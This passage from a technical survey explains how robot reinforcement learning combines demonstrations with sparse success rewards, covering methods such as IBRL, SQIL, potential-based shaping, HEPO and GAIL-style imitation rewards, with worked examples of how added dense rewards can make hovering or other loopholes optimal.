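Training starts with half of its data from the planner and drops that data once the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Keeping it longer slowed learning on every task except reaching a location. In both tyre tasks, runs that kept the planner's data until the agent reached 50% success did not converge within the step limit. Yet tyre rolling also failed when less than half of the initial data came from the planner. Schuck and colleagues conclude that the agent needs the planner's data to find a first solution, but that this data is too unlike the improved policy to help refine it.

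Besides affecting the reward, the simulator's success test therefore determines when the demonstrations are dropped and which planned episodes enter the dataset, since the software discards failures.

The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of simulated attempts. On the real four-legged robot, they succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at box pushing, 10 of 10 at setting a tyre upright and 8 of 10 at rolling one. They also finished faster than the planner, by more than 50% on some tasks. Two other reinforcement learners that the same team trained directly on the planner's dense cost succeeded in at most 4% of simulated attempts at these tasks. Pure imitation succeeded in at most 10%.

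This approach still requires a dense objective, but engineers design it for the planner, where they can adjust a cost and see the effect in minutes without training a policy. The engineers also had to add costs that made the planner use one consistent strategy. Without these costs, the planner succeeded slightly more often, but its demonstrations mixed pushing a tyre with the arm, the shoulder and the legs, and the learner failed completely.

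### Letting the critic choose between two policies

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, keep imitation and reinforcement learning in separate networks. Their method, IBRL, first trains an imitation policy μ on the demonstrations and then leaves it unchanged. At each step, both μ and the learning policy π propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher value:

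a* = argmax Q′(s, a), for a in {μ(s), π(s)}

The critic's target makes the same choice at the next state:

target = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′), for a′ in {μ(s′), π′(s′)}

IBRL addresses the weakness of 1-step backups in the plug task, where an untrained actor can keep the reward of 10 from reaching earlier steps. If the imitation policy reproduces the demonstrator's final push, IBRL's target for the step before is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, whatever action the actor would choose.

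Always taking the action with the higher Q-value can leave the learner stuck with a worse action if the critic's initial estimate for the better one is too low. A soft version therefore chooses each proposal with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β favours the higher-valued proposal more strongly. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same safeguard.

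IBRL never trains the actor to copy μ. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to several agents, notes the practical drawback that the trained system still needs the critic and the imitation policy to choose its actions.

In IBRL's three real-robot tasks, the only reward came from hand-coded success detectors. For lifting a foam block, the detector checked whether something was keeping the gripper from closing fully and whether the arm had risen at least 2 cm. For opening a drawer, it checked a side camera's image for a red patch that was visible only when the drawer was open. For hanging a red cloth on a hook, it checked that the gripper was open and that the red pixels were still and high enough in the image.

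On the cloth task, the hardest, IBRL succeeded in 85% of tests after 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps of practice, compared with 65% for imitation alone and 35% for the next-best reinforcement learning method. In the block task, the imitation policy failed every time the block started at the edge of the camera's view, which its demonstrations did not include. IBRL had encountered such positions during practice and succeeded in 95% of these tests.

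Hu and colleagues also compared IBRL with ROT, a method that replaces the outcome check with a dense reward for matching the demonstrated trajectories. IBRL did much better on four simulated tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and ROT had far less practice than in its original experiments. In a more direct test, they added the matching reward to IBRL's sparse reward. This did not help and sometimes hurt performance, which they attribute to the difficulty of balancing the two rewards.

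### Human corrections on real robots

*SERL* (2024) packages RLPD as software for training real robots from demonstrations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections to SERL. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations in one buffer, and a second buffer stores the data the robot collects as it practices. When the robot gets stuck, a person can take over with a hand controller.

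The corrections go into both buffers, but the policy's own transitions go only into the practice buffer. RLPD draws half of each batch from the small demonstration buffer, so the learner replays a correction much more often than an ordinary practice step. The critic and actor otherwise learn as in RLPD, and no loss trains the actor to copy the person. A trained image classifier estimates success and supplies the binary reward. Grasping tasks also have a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements.

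After 1.5 hours of training, the robot inserted a computer memory card in 100% of tests, compared with 29% for imitation from a similar amount of human data. It assembled a whole shelf from separately trained steps in 10 out of 10 tests, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation. The gain was small where imitation already worked well. For example, success at clipping a cable rose from 95% to 100%.

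Luo and colleagues warn that if a person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the critic overestimates values early in training. They recommend brief, specific corrections, with the robot exploring on its own in between. They used 30 demonstrations instead of corrections for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because the movement was too fast to correct.

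Success labels can also train a robot that already has broad skills: Xu and colleagues' RL Token starts from a large pretrained robot policy.

### SQIL: a reward for every demonstrated step

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, keep the replay buffer but remove the task reward. Every demonstration transition earns 1 and every transition the agent collects earns 0, even if it completes the task. Each batch contains equal numbers of both. The loss is

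L = δ²(D_demo, 1) + λδ²(D_agent, 0)

where δ²(D, r) is the average over dataset D of

(Q(s, a) − [r + γV(s′)])², with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

V is a smooth version of the highest action value in a state. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), so higher-valued actions are more likely.

DDPGfD would learn nothing if all its rewards were 0. SQIL avoids this by rewarding every recorded step, whether or not it completes the task. The agent can also learn to recover after drifting off course. An action that leads back to a demonstrated state gets a reward of 0, but its target includes the high value of that state. Ordinary behaviour cloning cannot learn to recover from the same recordings, because they contain no examples of being off course.

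Reddy and colleagues tested recovery in a driving game by starting the car at a right angle to the road, which no demonstration had shown. SQIL scored 375, behaviour cloning −45 and the expert 480. In a moon-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed 89% of the time. Success fell to 12% when training left out the agent's own transitions, which shows that SQIL depends on this zero-reward data.

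The method has a theoretical link to behaviour cloning. Reddy and colleagues start with the usual cloning loss and add a penalty on the size of the rewards that the critic's values imply. The gradient of this combined loss is proportional to

∇[δ²(D_demo, 1) + λδ²(D_agent, 0) + V(s₀)]

This is SQIL's gradient, apart from the term for the starting state s₀. The constant reward of 1 therefore encourages imitation over many steps and does not indicate whether an attempt succeeded. Ground truth affects training only indirectly, for example when someone selects successful demonstrations.

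As the agent improves, its buffer fills with steps that resemble the demonstrations but have a reward of 0. If the agent copies a demonstrated step exactly, the critic trains on that step with a reward of 1 in the demonstration half of the batch and 0 in the agent's half. With λ = 1, the effective reward settles at about 0.5, and equal sampling keeps it from falling further. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training once the loss has converged.

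These rewards also remove the incentive to improve on the demonstrator. Under the plug's sparse reward, a ten-step insertion has a higher return than the demonstrator's 25-step one. Under SQIL with γ = 0.99, copying all 25 steps at an effective reward of 0.5 returns about 11.1, ignoring the smoothing in V. A ten-step insertion by a new route gets 0 at every step, the same as a failed attempt. The agent might still do better than an inconsistent demonstrator by copying the most common actions more reliably, but the rewards give it no way to recognise a better strategy.

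The published scores are consistent with this limit. From the usual starting positions, SQIL matched the expert's score of 704 in the driving game and landed successfully 88% of the time, compared with the expert's 89%. The 88% comes from SQIL's best 100 consecutive episodes, and selecting those episodes required knowing the true outcomes.

A task reward gives the agent more freedom, including to exploit mistakes in the task. In one of R2D3's tasks, the demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed against a sensor and held a door open. R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the door open after the block was gone. It then collected the apple without stacking anything and earned the full reward. SQIL would have given no reward for these new steps. After the developers fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks.

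## When an added dense reward changes which behaviour is best

A laboratory could keep the reward of 10 for an insertion and add a learned reward, such as a progress score between 0 and 1 for each camera image. The agent then maximises the sum of the two, and the behaviour with the highest sum may never complete the task.

### Ninety for hovering, 35 for inserting

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps but ends early if the plug goes in. An arm that holds the plug just above the socket, at a progress score of 0.9, earns 0.9 on every step and 90 in total. An arm that completes the insertion on step 25 earns 10 for the success and at most 1 per step for progress, so at most 35. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering still earns more, at about 57 compared with at most 30 for insertion.

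An agent trained on this sum learns to hover, and a better learning algorithm would only make it hover more reliably. This can happen even when the progress model is accurate, since 0.9 is a fair score for a plug just above its socket. Hovering yields a higher total reward because the agent receives the score at every step, while success ends the episode and stops any further reward.

An engineer could raise the success reward above 65, or multiply the progress score by a weight below about 0.15. Both thresholds depend on episode length. With 1,000 steps, hovering earns 900 and the success reward would have to exceed 875. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) describes the search for a good weight as tedious and computationally intensive.

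Rewarding only increases in the score creates a different loophole. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on each lap.

### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It starts from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. Any function of the state will do, including a progress score. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

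F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The first potential depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that the last term vanishes in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

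With γ = 0.99, each step of hovering at a score of 0.9 now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. Riding in a loop no longer gives a net gain either, because moving from a score of 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.391 and moving back subtracts 0.405.

The same result follows from the critic's equations. The optimal values for the task reward satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

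Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the equation for optimal values under the shaped reward, so those values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it does not change which action has the highest value.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any extra reward that depends on the transition but does not have this form makes the wrong policy optimal in at least one task. This does not mean that such a reward does harm in every task.

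### Why the terminal potential must be zero

Real episodes end, so the end term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on what the agent did. Suppose success earns 1, and a safety stop ends the episode if the plug jams against the rim, where the progress score Φ is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, jamming the plug on step 5 gives an end term of about 0.86. A careful insertion that takes 100 steps earns about 0.73 in total, half from the success reward and half from the end term, so the agent does better by jamming the plug.

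Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes both end terms. The return is then 0 for the jam and 0.37 for the insertion. The last step of each episode subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

### What happens without a task reward

By the theorem, potential shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general result that this shaping shifts every policy's value equally. If the task reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie both before and after shaping. The table applies this to the plug, with γ = 0.99 and starting and terminal potentials of 0.

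| Reward | Hover for 100 steps | Insert on step 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 7.9 |
| Success reward plus raw progress | about 57 | at most 30 |
| Success reward plus change in potential | 0 | 7.9 |
| Change in potential only | 0 | 0 |

A progress model in potential form therefore cannot replace the success check. If a system has no task reward and keeps the terminal potential, it ranks policies only by the end term. The model's score for the final state, including any mistakes, then serves as the task reward.

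### No promise of faster learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store their Q-values in a table. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to each initial Q-value. Given the same experience, both make identical updates, and they behave identically under almost all common rules for choosing actions.

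Shaping is thus equivalent to an initial guess about the value of each state, and its benefit depends on how good the guess is. If the guess is perfect, meaning Φ(s) equals the best achievable return from s, the best action has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once.

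Experiments with potential-based shaping have had mixed results. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials built from distances and subgoals substantially reduced learning time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed for a humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping rewards. Lee and colleagues found that potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone across 29 simulated robot tasks. However, they used each benchmark's existing dense reward as the potential. The benchmark designers had written these rewards to be collected at every step, so they may have been poor estimates of a state's value.

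### Potentials that change during training

A learned progress model may continue to train alongside the policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that vary over time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The sum still cancels, because the score added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. The cancellation fails if the software scores both ends of each transition with the newest model. Suppose a state scores 0.9 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers that to 0.6 before the next step. The agent gains 0.9 but loses only 0.6, which leaves it about 0.3 of reward unrelated to the task. Freezing the model during each episode prevents this.

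Replay buffers add another problem because old transitions carry rewards from earlier versions of the model, so the critic learns from several potentials whose differences may not cancel. Recomputing the stored rewards restores a single potential, but the correct shaped values, Q* − Φ, then change with every update to the model, and the critic has to keep adjusting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

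In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed another approach, which converts an arbitrary dense reward into a potential over states, actions and time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change which policy is best. They proposed reducing the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone.

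### Two reports on raw progress

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, compared the two ways of using a progress score. They had GPT-4o split each simulated manipulation task into subtasks and write a Python function that computes progress from the positions of the robot and the objects. The reward combines the change in this potential with a bonus when the simulator's success condition holds:

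R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus × 1[success]

On the harder tasks, such as picking an object out of a hole, this reward led to nearly 100% success, while the competing methods stayed below 15%. The team then used the progress score itself as the reward. Success rose and then fell, even as the reward per episode kept rising. They conclude that some failed attempts earned high rewards. The modified reward apparently also left out the success bonus, so the experiment does not separate the effect of using raw progress from that of losing the ground-truth signal.

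The generated function for the pick-and-place example could have this effect. It returns a score between 2 and 3 while the robot carries the object towards its goal, but only 1.0 once the object arrives. Used as a raw reward, this score rewards the agent for keeping the object just short of the goal. In potential form, the score still lowers the reward on the step that completes the task, but the agent has already received the matching increases on the way, so the success bonus still determines which policy is best.

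In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for a robot whose only reward is a vision-language model's progress estimates. They tested potential-based shaping but found that "simply using the absolute reward is sufficient". They give no figures for this comparison, but their set-up makes the result plausible.

Real-robot episodes last 20 steps. If a completed task keeps its full score until the episode ends, finishing early and staying there earns more than hovering at 90% progress. Because the agent receives no success signal, potential-based shaping would have had no task reward to preserve. With the real robot's discount factor of 0.9, its end term after 20 steps would be only about 12% of the final progress score.

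Absolute progress works in this setting only if near misses score lower than completion. SOLE-R1's training data included failed attempts. When Schroeder and colleagues instead trained a version on expert recordings, with reversed clips as the only examples of failure, agents more often earned high scores by hovering near objects or blocking the camera's view of a failure. Their evaluation was lenient, because an attempt counted as a success if it met the success condition at any moment, even if the robot then undid its work.

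### Learning how much to trust the dense reward

An engineer who is unsure about a dense reward can let the true reward determine its weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train a weight z for each state and action:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

Here r is the true reward and f is the shaping reward. The policy maximises r̃, while a second learning process adjusts the weight z to maximise the true reward that the resulting policy earns. One version works backwards through the latest policy update to calculate how a slightly different weight would have changed the policy, and whether that change would have increased the true reward.

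The method was tested on balancing a pole on a cart, where the true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole, and two versions of the method raised the average weight on this reward from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. The shaping reward was then reversed to penalise good pushes. Performance stayed low when this reward was simply added to the true reward, and also when the 2015 conversion to a potential was used. The weights learned by the method turned negative, and two versions of it kept the pole up for about 180 of a possible 200 steps.

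Separate weights for each state take more learning than a single learned weight, which worked better when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The separate weights did better when the shaping reward was helpful for a pole leaning one way and harmful for a pole leaning the other.

This test is easier than inserting a plug because an untrained agent soon drops the pole, so it receives informative true rewards from the start. The update to z is multiplied by the critic's estimate of the true return. In the plug task, no true reward moves that estimate away from 0 before the first success, so nothing in the update to the weights discourages hovering.

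### Forbidding a loss of true reward

Constrained optimisation instead sets a minimum level of performance on the true reward. Let J be a policy's return from the task reward and H its return from the dense one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, introduced EIPO, which maximises J + H but requires the policy to do at least as well on J as a second policy trained on the task reward alone. In EIPO, the dense reward is a bonus for exploration. HEPO, the method of Lee and colleagues, changes the comparison to a policy π_H trained only on the dense reward:

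maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

HEPO enforces this by training π to maximise (1 + α)J + H and adjusting α throughout. If π_H inserts the plug in 40% of attempts and π in only 25%, α rises and the success reward counts for more. Once π overtakes π_H, α falls. Each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it.

Across the 29 tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the benchmark's dense reward alone. EIPO did not improve on that policy, and a fixed mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse. Lee and colleagues attribute EIPO's weakness to its reference policy, which is trained on the task reward alone. Such training often produces poor results on complex robot tasks, so the reference policy sets a low minimum for EIPO to meet.

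In another HEPO experiment, twelve graduate students wrote dense rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. With the students' rewards, ordinary training scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94, where 1 is the performance of ordinary training with the benchmark's expert-written reward. Two of the students had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

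Neither constraint would necessarily stop the plug-inserting arm from hovering. A policy trained only on progress learns to hover and never inserts the plug, so J(π_H) = 0. A policy trained only on the sparse reward may also score 0 because it never finds the socket. If the reference policy scores 0, the constraint is J(π) ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies, and hovering still has the highest total, 90 against at most 35. The constraint excludes hovering only when the reference policy completes some insertions.

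## Mixing an imitation reward with a task reward

A dense reward can measure how closely each of the agent's steps resembles a demonstration, instead of measuring progress. Many systems add such an imitation reward to a ground-truth reward for the task.

### How a discriminator becomes a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which learns from demonstrations without any task reward. It trains the policy alongside a discriminator D(s, a), a network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. Papers differ on whether 0 or 1 stands for the demonstrations; here it is 1.

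Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the pairs it visits.
2. An update to the discriminator increases the average of log D(s, a) over demonstrated pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the agent's pairs. This pushes D towards 1 for demonstrations and towards 0 for the agent.
3. Each of the agent's steps earns r = −log(1 − D(s, a)), and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more. Ho and Ermon used TRPO, which limits how far one noisy update can change the policy.

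The reward for a given action changes as the policy does. Let ρ_π(s, a) be how often the agent visits a pair, with later visits counted for less, and let ρ_E(s, a) be the same for the demonstrator. The best possible discriminator outputs ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), which makes the reward

r = log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π)

The reward is log 3 (about 1.10) for a pair that the demonstrator visits twice as often as the agent, log 2 (about 0.69) for a pair that both visit equally often, and 0 for a pair that never occurs in the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon proved that training against the best discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. An agent that reached zero divergence would also match the demonstrator's return under any task reward, because the expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs.

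An agent can match a demonstration closely and still fail the task. If it reproduces only the first 24 steps of a 25-step plug insertion, it matches 96% of the demonstration but doesn't insert the plug. The discriminator's objective doesn't weight the last step more heavily than the others.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. The demonstrations came from policies trained on each benchmark's true reward, so they already depended on ground truth. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as those policies had needed to learn from the true reward.

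### Six manipulation tasks with both rewards

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, combined GAIL with a task reward to train a simulated robot arm from camera images:

r = λ r_GAIL + (1 − λ) r_task

They set λ to 0.5 and capped r_GAIL at 10. The task reward depends only on the current stage. For stacking one block on another, it is 0 at first, 0.125 once the gripper reaches the block, 0.25 once the block is off the table and 1.0 once it is on the other block. The agent receives the reward for its current stage at every step of a fixed-length episode. A person recorded 30 demonstrations of each task in under half an hour.

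| Task | Steps per episode | Highest task reward per step | Better single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100 | 1.0 | Task |
| Stack two blocks | 500 | 1.0 | Task |
| Lift two blocks off the table | 1,000 | 2.0 | Task |
| Put a toy in a box and lift the box | 500 | 2.0 | Task |
| Pour small balls from a mug | 500 | 0.1 per ball poured | Imitation |
| Sort toys into two boxes | 1,000 | 1 per toy, up to 4 | Task |

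Agents trained with both rewards solved all six tasks, with occasional failures, but agents trained with only one of the rewards did not. Combining the rewards also gave the highest returns on every task, although the task reward alone did equally well at lifting a block. Zhu and colleagues suggest random exploration is enough for such a short task. For pouring, they suggest movements resembling the demonstrations are usually enough.

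In a task that required lifting two blocks off the table, the agent with only the task reward learned faster at first, but the agent with both rewards later overtook it by discovering a strategy that no demonstrator had used. The imitation reward had worked against this strategy, and Zhu and colleagues describe its signals as contradictory.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the stacking task. Successful versions had average returns above 400, out of a possible 500. Agents trained with only one of the two rewards had returns between 200 and 300, and they say these agents learned only to lift. Under their reward values, though, lifting without stacking earns at most 0.25 × 500 = 125, so these agents may have stacked the blocks in some episodes.

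The policies that learned from the combined reward were run on a real arm without further training. They lifted a block in 64% of 25 trials and stacked two blocks in 35% of 20 trials.

### Task knowledge outside the two rewards

Every agent in the comparison between single rewards also received additional knowledge about the task, which complicates the comparison. Zhu and colleagues wrote functions that use the simulator's state to determine which stage the task has reached. These functions set the task reward and also sort the demonstration states by stage. Many training episodes then start from a demonstrated state, as in Nair and colleagues' tower-building experiments, and each stage is equally likely to be chosen.

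The agent with only the task reward therefore still learned from demonstrations, through its starting states. When Zhu and colleagues removed these starts, the same agent learned very slowly. The agent with only the imitation reward likewise benefited from ground truth, because the hand-written stage functions determined where it practised.

Choosing the discriminator's inputs also relies on task knowledge. For stacking, the inputs are the positions of the two blocks relative to the gripper, without the arm's joints. When the full arm state was included, the discriminator could distinguish the agent from the demonstrator by irrelevant details of how the arm moved, and returns fell into the lower group. Returns also fell into that group when the critic learned from camera images instead of the simulator's exact state.

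### What the weight and the cap decide

Equal weights do not give the two rewards equal influence. Suppose one stacking agent holds the block in the air just as the demonstrators did, with D = 0.9. Its imitation reward is 2.30 and its task reward is 0.25. Another agent has stacked the blocks, but in a way less like the demonstrations, with D = 0.5. Its imitation reward is 0.69 and its task reward is 1.0. The table gives the combined reward per step.

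| Weight λ on imitation | Holding the block | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.69 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

Holding the block earns more once λ exceeds about 0.32. The cap at 10 does not matter here because it applies only when D is above about 0.99995. At the cap, holding the block would earn 5.1 per step with equal weights, and stacking would earn more only if λ were below about 0.07. The cap limits the effect of extreme discriminator outputs but still allows an imitation reward ten times the highest stacking reward. With a cap at 1 and equal weights, stacking would instead earn more than holding, at 0.85 versus 0.63 per step.

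Yet Zhu and colleagues found that any λ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well for stacking, probably because the discriminator keeps training. If the agent holds the block five times as often as the demonstrators did, the best discriminator's output for those steps falls to 1/6 and the imitation reward to 0.18. Holding then earns only 0.22 per step at equal weights. This correction depends on the discriminator keeping up with the policy. Unlike potential-based shaping, the combined reward isn't guaranteed to preserve the task's optimal policies.

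The fixed episode lengths also matter, because r_GAIL is never negative and would otherwise reward an agent for delaying the end of an episode.

### Better results than a poor demonstration

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, gave the combined reward a theoretical basis. Their method, POfD, maximises

η(π) − λ₁ D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) + λ₂ H(π)

where η is the return from the task reward, D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and H rewards varied actions. With D near 1 for demonstrations, each step earns r − λ₁ log(1 − D), which is the task reward plus a weighted GAIL reward.

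Kang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the new policy's return, assuming that early in training the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by an average margin of at least δ. The bound contains a bonus of δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for γ = 0.99, and a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the demonstrator. Staying close to the demonstrator therefore helps while the demonstrator is better. Once the agent catches up, the assumption fails and the bound no longer justifies imitation, but the imitation term remains in the objective.

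Kang and colleagues deliberately used poor demonstrations. For most tasks, they stopped training a policy on the benchmark's dense reward early and recorded one of its attempts. They then gave POfD a sparse reward, such as 1 each time a simulated walker had moved forward by a set distance. On the two-legged Walker2d, the demonstration scored 1,701 on the original dense reward, a fully trained policy scored 6,717 and POfD scored 7,687. On a simulated humanoid, the demonstration scored 2,800, the fully trained policy 9,575 and POfD 9,823, but POfD's results varied too much for this small lead to mean much.

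GAIL and DDPGfD both settled at about the level of the poor demonstration on several of these tasks, so DDPGfD's access to a task reward was not enough by itself to surpass the demonstrator. Kang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on very little data. Unlike DDPGfD, POfD does not need rewards in the recordings, so the ground-truth signal can come only from the agent's own attempts.

### Motion priors: style from data, goals from code

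In computer animation and humanoid robotics, the imitation reward is usually limited to making movement look natural. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trains simulated characters to move naturally while pursuing goals such as reaching a location or striking a target. A hand-coded reward specifies the goal, and a discriminator trained on motion clips supplies a style reward. Each reward has a weight of 0.5.

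The discriminator in an adversarial motion prior (AMP) scores the change from one state to the next, because motion clips do not record actions. Training pushes its output d towards 1 for the clips and −1 for the character, and the style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²]

This reward is 1 at d = 1, 0.75 at d = 0 and 0 at d = −1. It never exceeds 1, so it is easier to balance against the task reward than a reward capped at 10.

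Zhu and colleagues' discriminator scores the positions of objects and ignores the arm. AMP's discriminator instead scores the body's movements without any information about the goal, so it cannot specify the task. One AMP character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, using separate clips of walking and punching. No clip showed the two together, so the task reward had to determine when to switch.

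The style reward can also prevent success. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. It reached 0.90 of the maximum task return with varied clips of walking, jogging and running, but only 0.46 with walking clips alone, because it kept walking when the target speed required a run. In this setting, the imitation reward mainly improved the quality of movement. Characters trained on the task reward without motion data performed about as well on the tasks as AMP did, but moved much less naturally.

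When Peng and colleagues trained characters on the style reward alone, the characters closely reproduced many acrobatic clips. For the front flip, however, the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling, which resembled the clip well enough to earn some reward.

Recent humanoid controllers use the same division. *DAMP* (2026) adds a weighted style reward to a task reward for walking, and *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026) does the same for fighting characters. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another for walking and running, along with a hand-coded reward that covers speed, posture, smoothness, energy use and falls. In *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators*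 (2026), the style reward has the larger weight, 1.75 against 1.0, but its discriminator excludes the arm so that the arm can adapt to the cart.

*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi et al., 2026) replaces the discriminator with a generative model pretrained on human motion. At each step, it adds noise to the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's movement and has the model reconstruct it. The imitation reward is higher the closer the actual movement is to the reconstruction. Cheng and colleagues point out that a swing can look natural and still be mistimed. For tennis, the generative model also receives the hitting target and the time left until contact, and the task reward applies only around the moment of contact. A single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes this way, but not with the task reward alone or when the generative model lacked the target and timing information.

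### Surpassing the demonstrator or specifying the task

Zhu and colleagues credit the task reward with allowing their agents to outperform the people who demonstrated the tasks. On this reading, imitation brings an agent near the demonstrator's level and the task reward takes it further. But the agents could also have succeeded because only the ground-truth reward specified the task, which would give imitation less credit. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that imitation objectives optimise agreement with demonstrated actions, not task success. Its method turns an imitation policy into a dense reward but keeps the sparse task reward dominant.

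An experiment that varied the number and quality of demonstrations helps separate the two readings. In *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards*, Kinose and Taniguchi (2019) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box and to strike a ball into a goal. They added log D to a binary reward given at each step when the ball was in place. The scores count these steps out of 100.

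| Task and number of demonstrations | Demonstrator | Imitation reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing, 1 | 87.0 | 2.5 | 76.0 |
| Throwing, 15 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Striking, 5 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 72.6 |
| Striking, 15 | 38.7 | 30.9 | 67.8 |

For throwing, one demonstration gave the discriminator too little information to specify the task, and the task reward made up most of the difference. Fifteen good demonstrations gave it enough information, and the task reward then added almost nothing. For striking, the demonstrators were mediocre, and only agents with a task reward surpassed them. Supervised imitation followed by reinforcement learning also scored 56.5 with five demonstrations, so the improvement did not depend on a discriminator.

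Each reading fits some conditions. The claim that imitation never specifies the task is too strong, given the results for throwing with 15 demonstrations and the tasks on which GAIL matched its demonstrators. But where the combined agent did much better than imitation alone, the success signal provided information that the demonstrations lacked, so "learning from demonstrations" describes only part of how that agent was trained.

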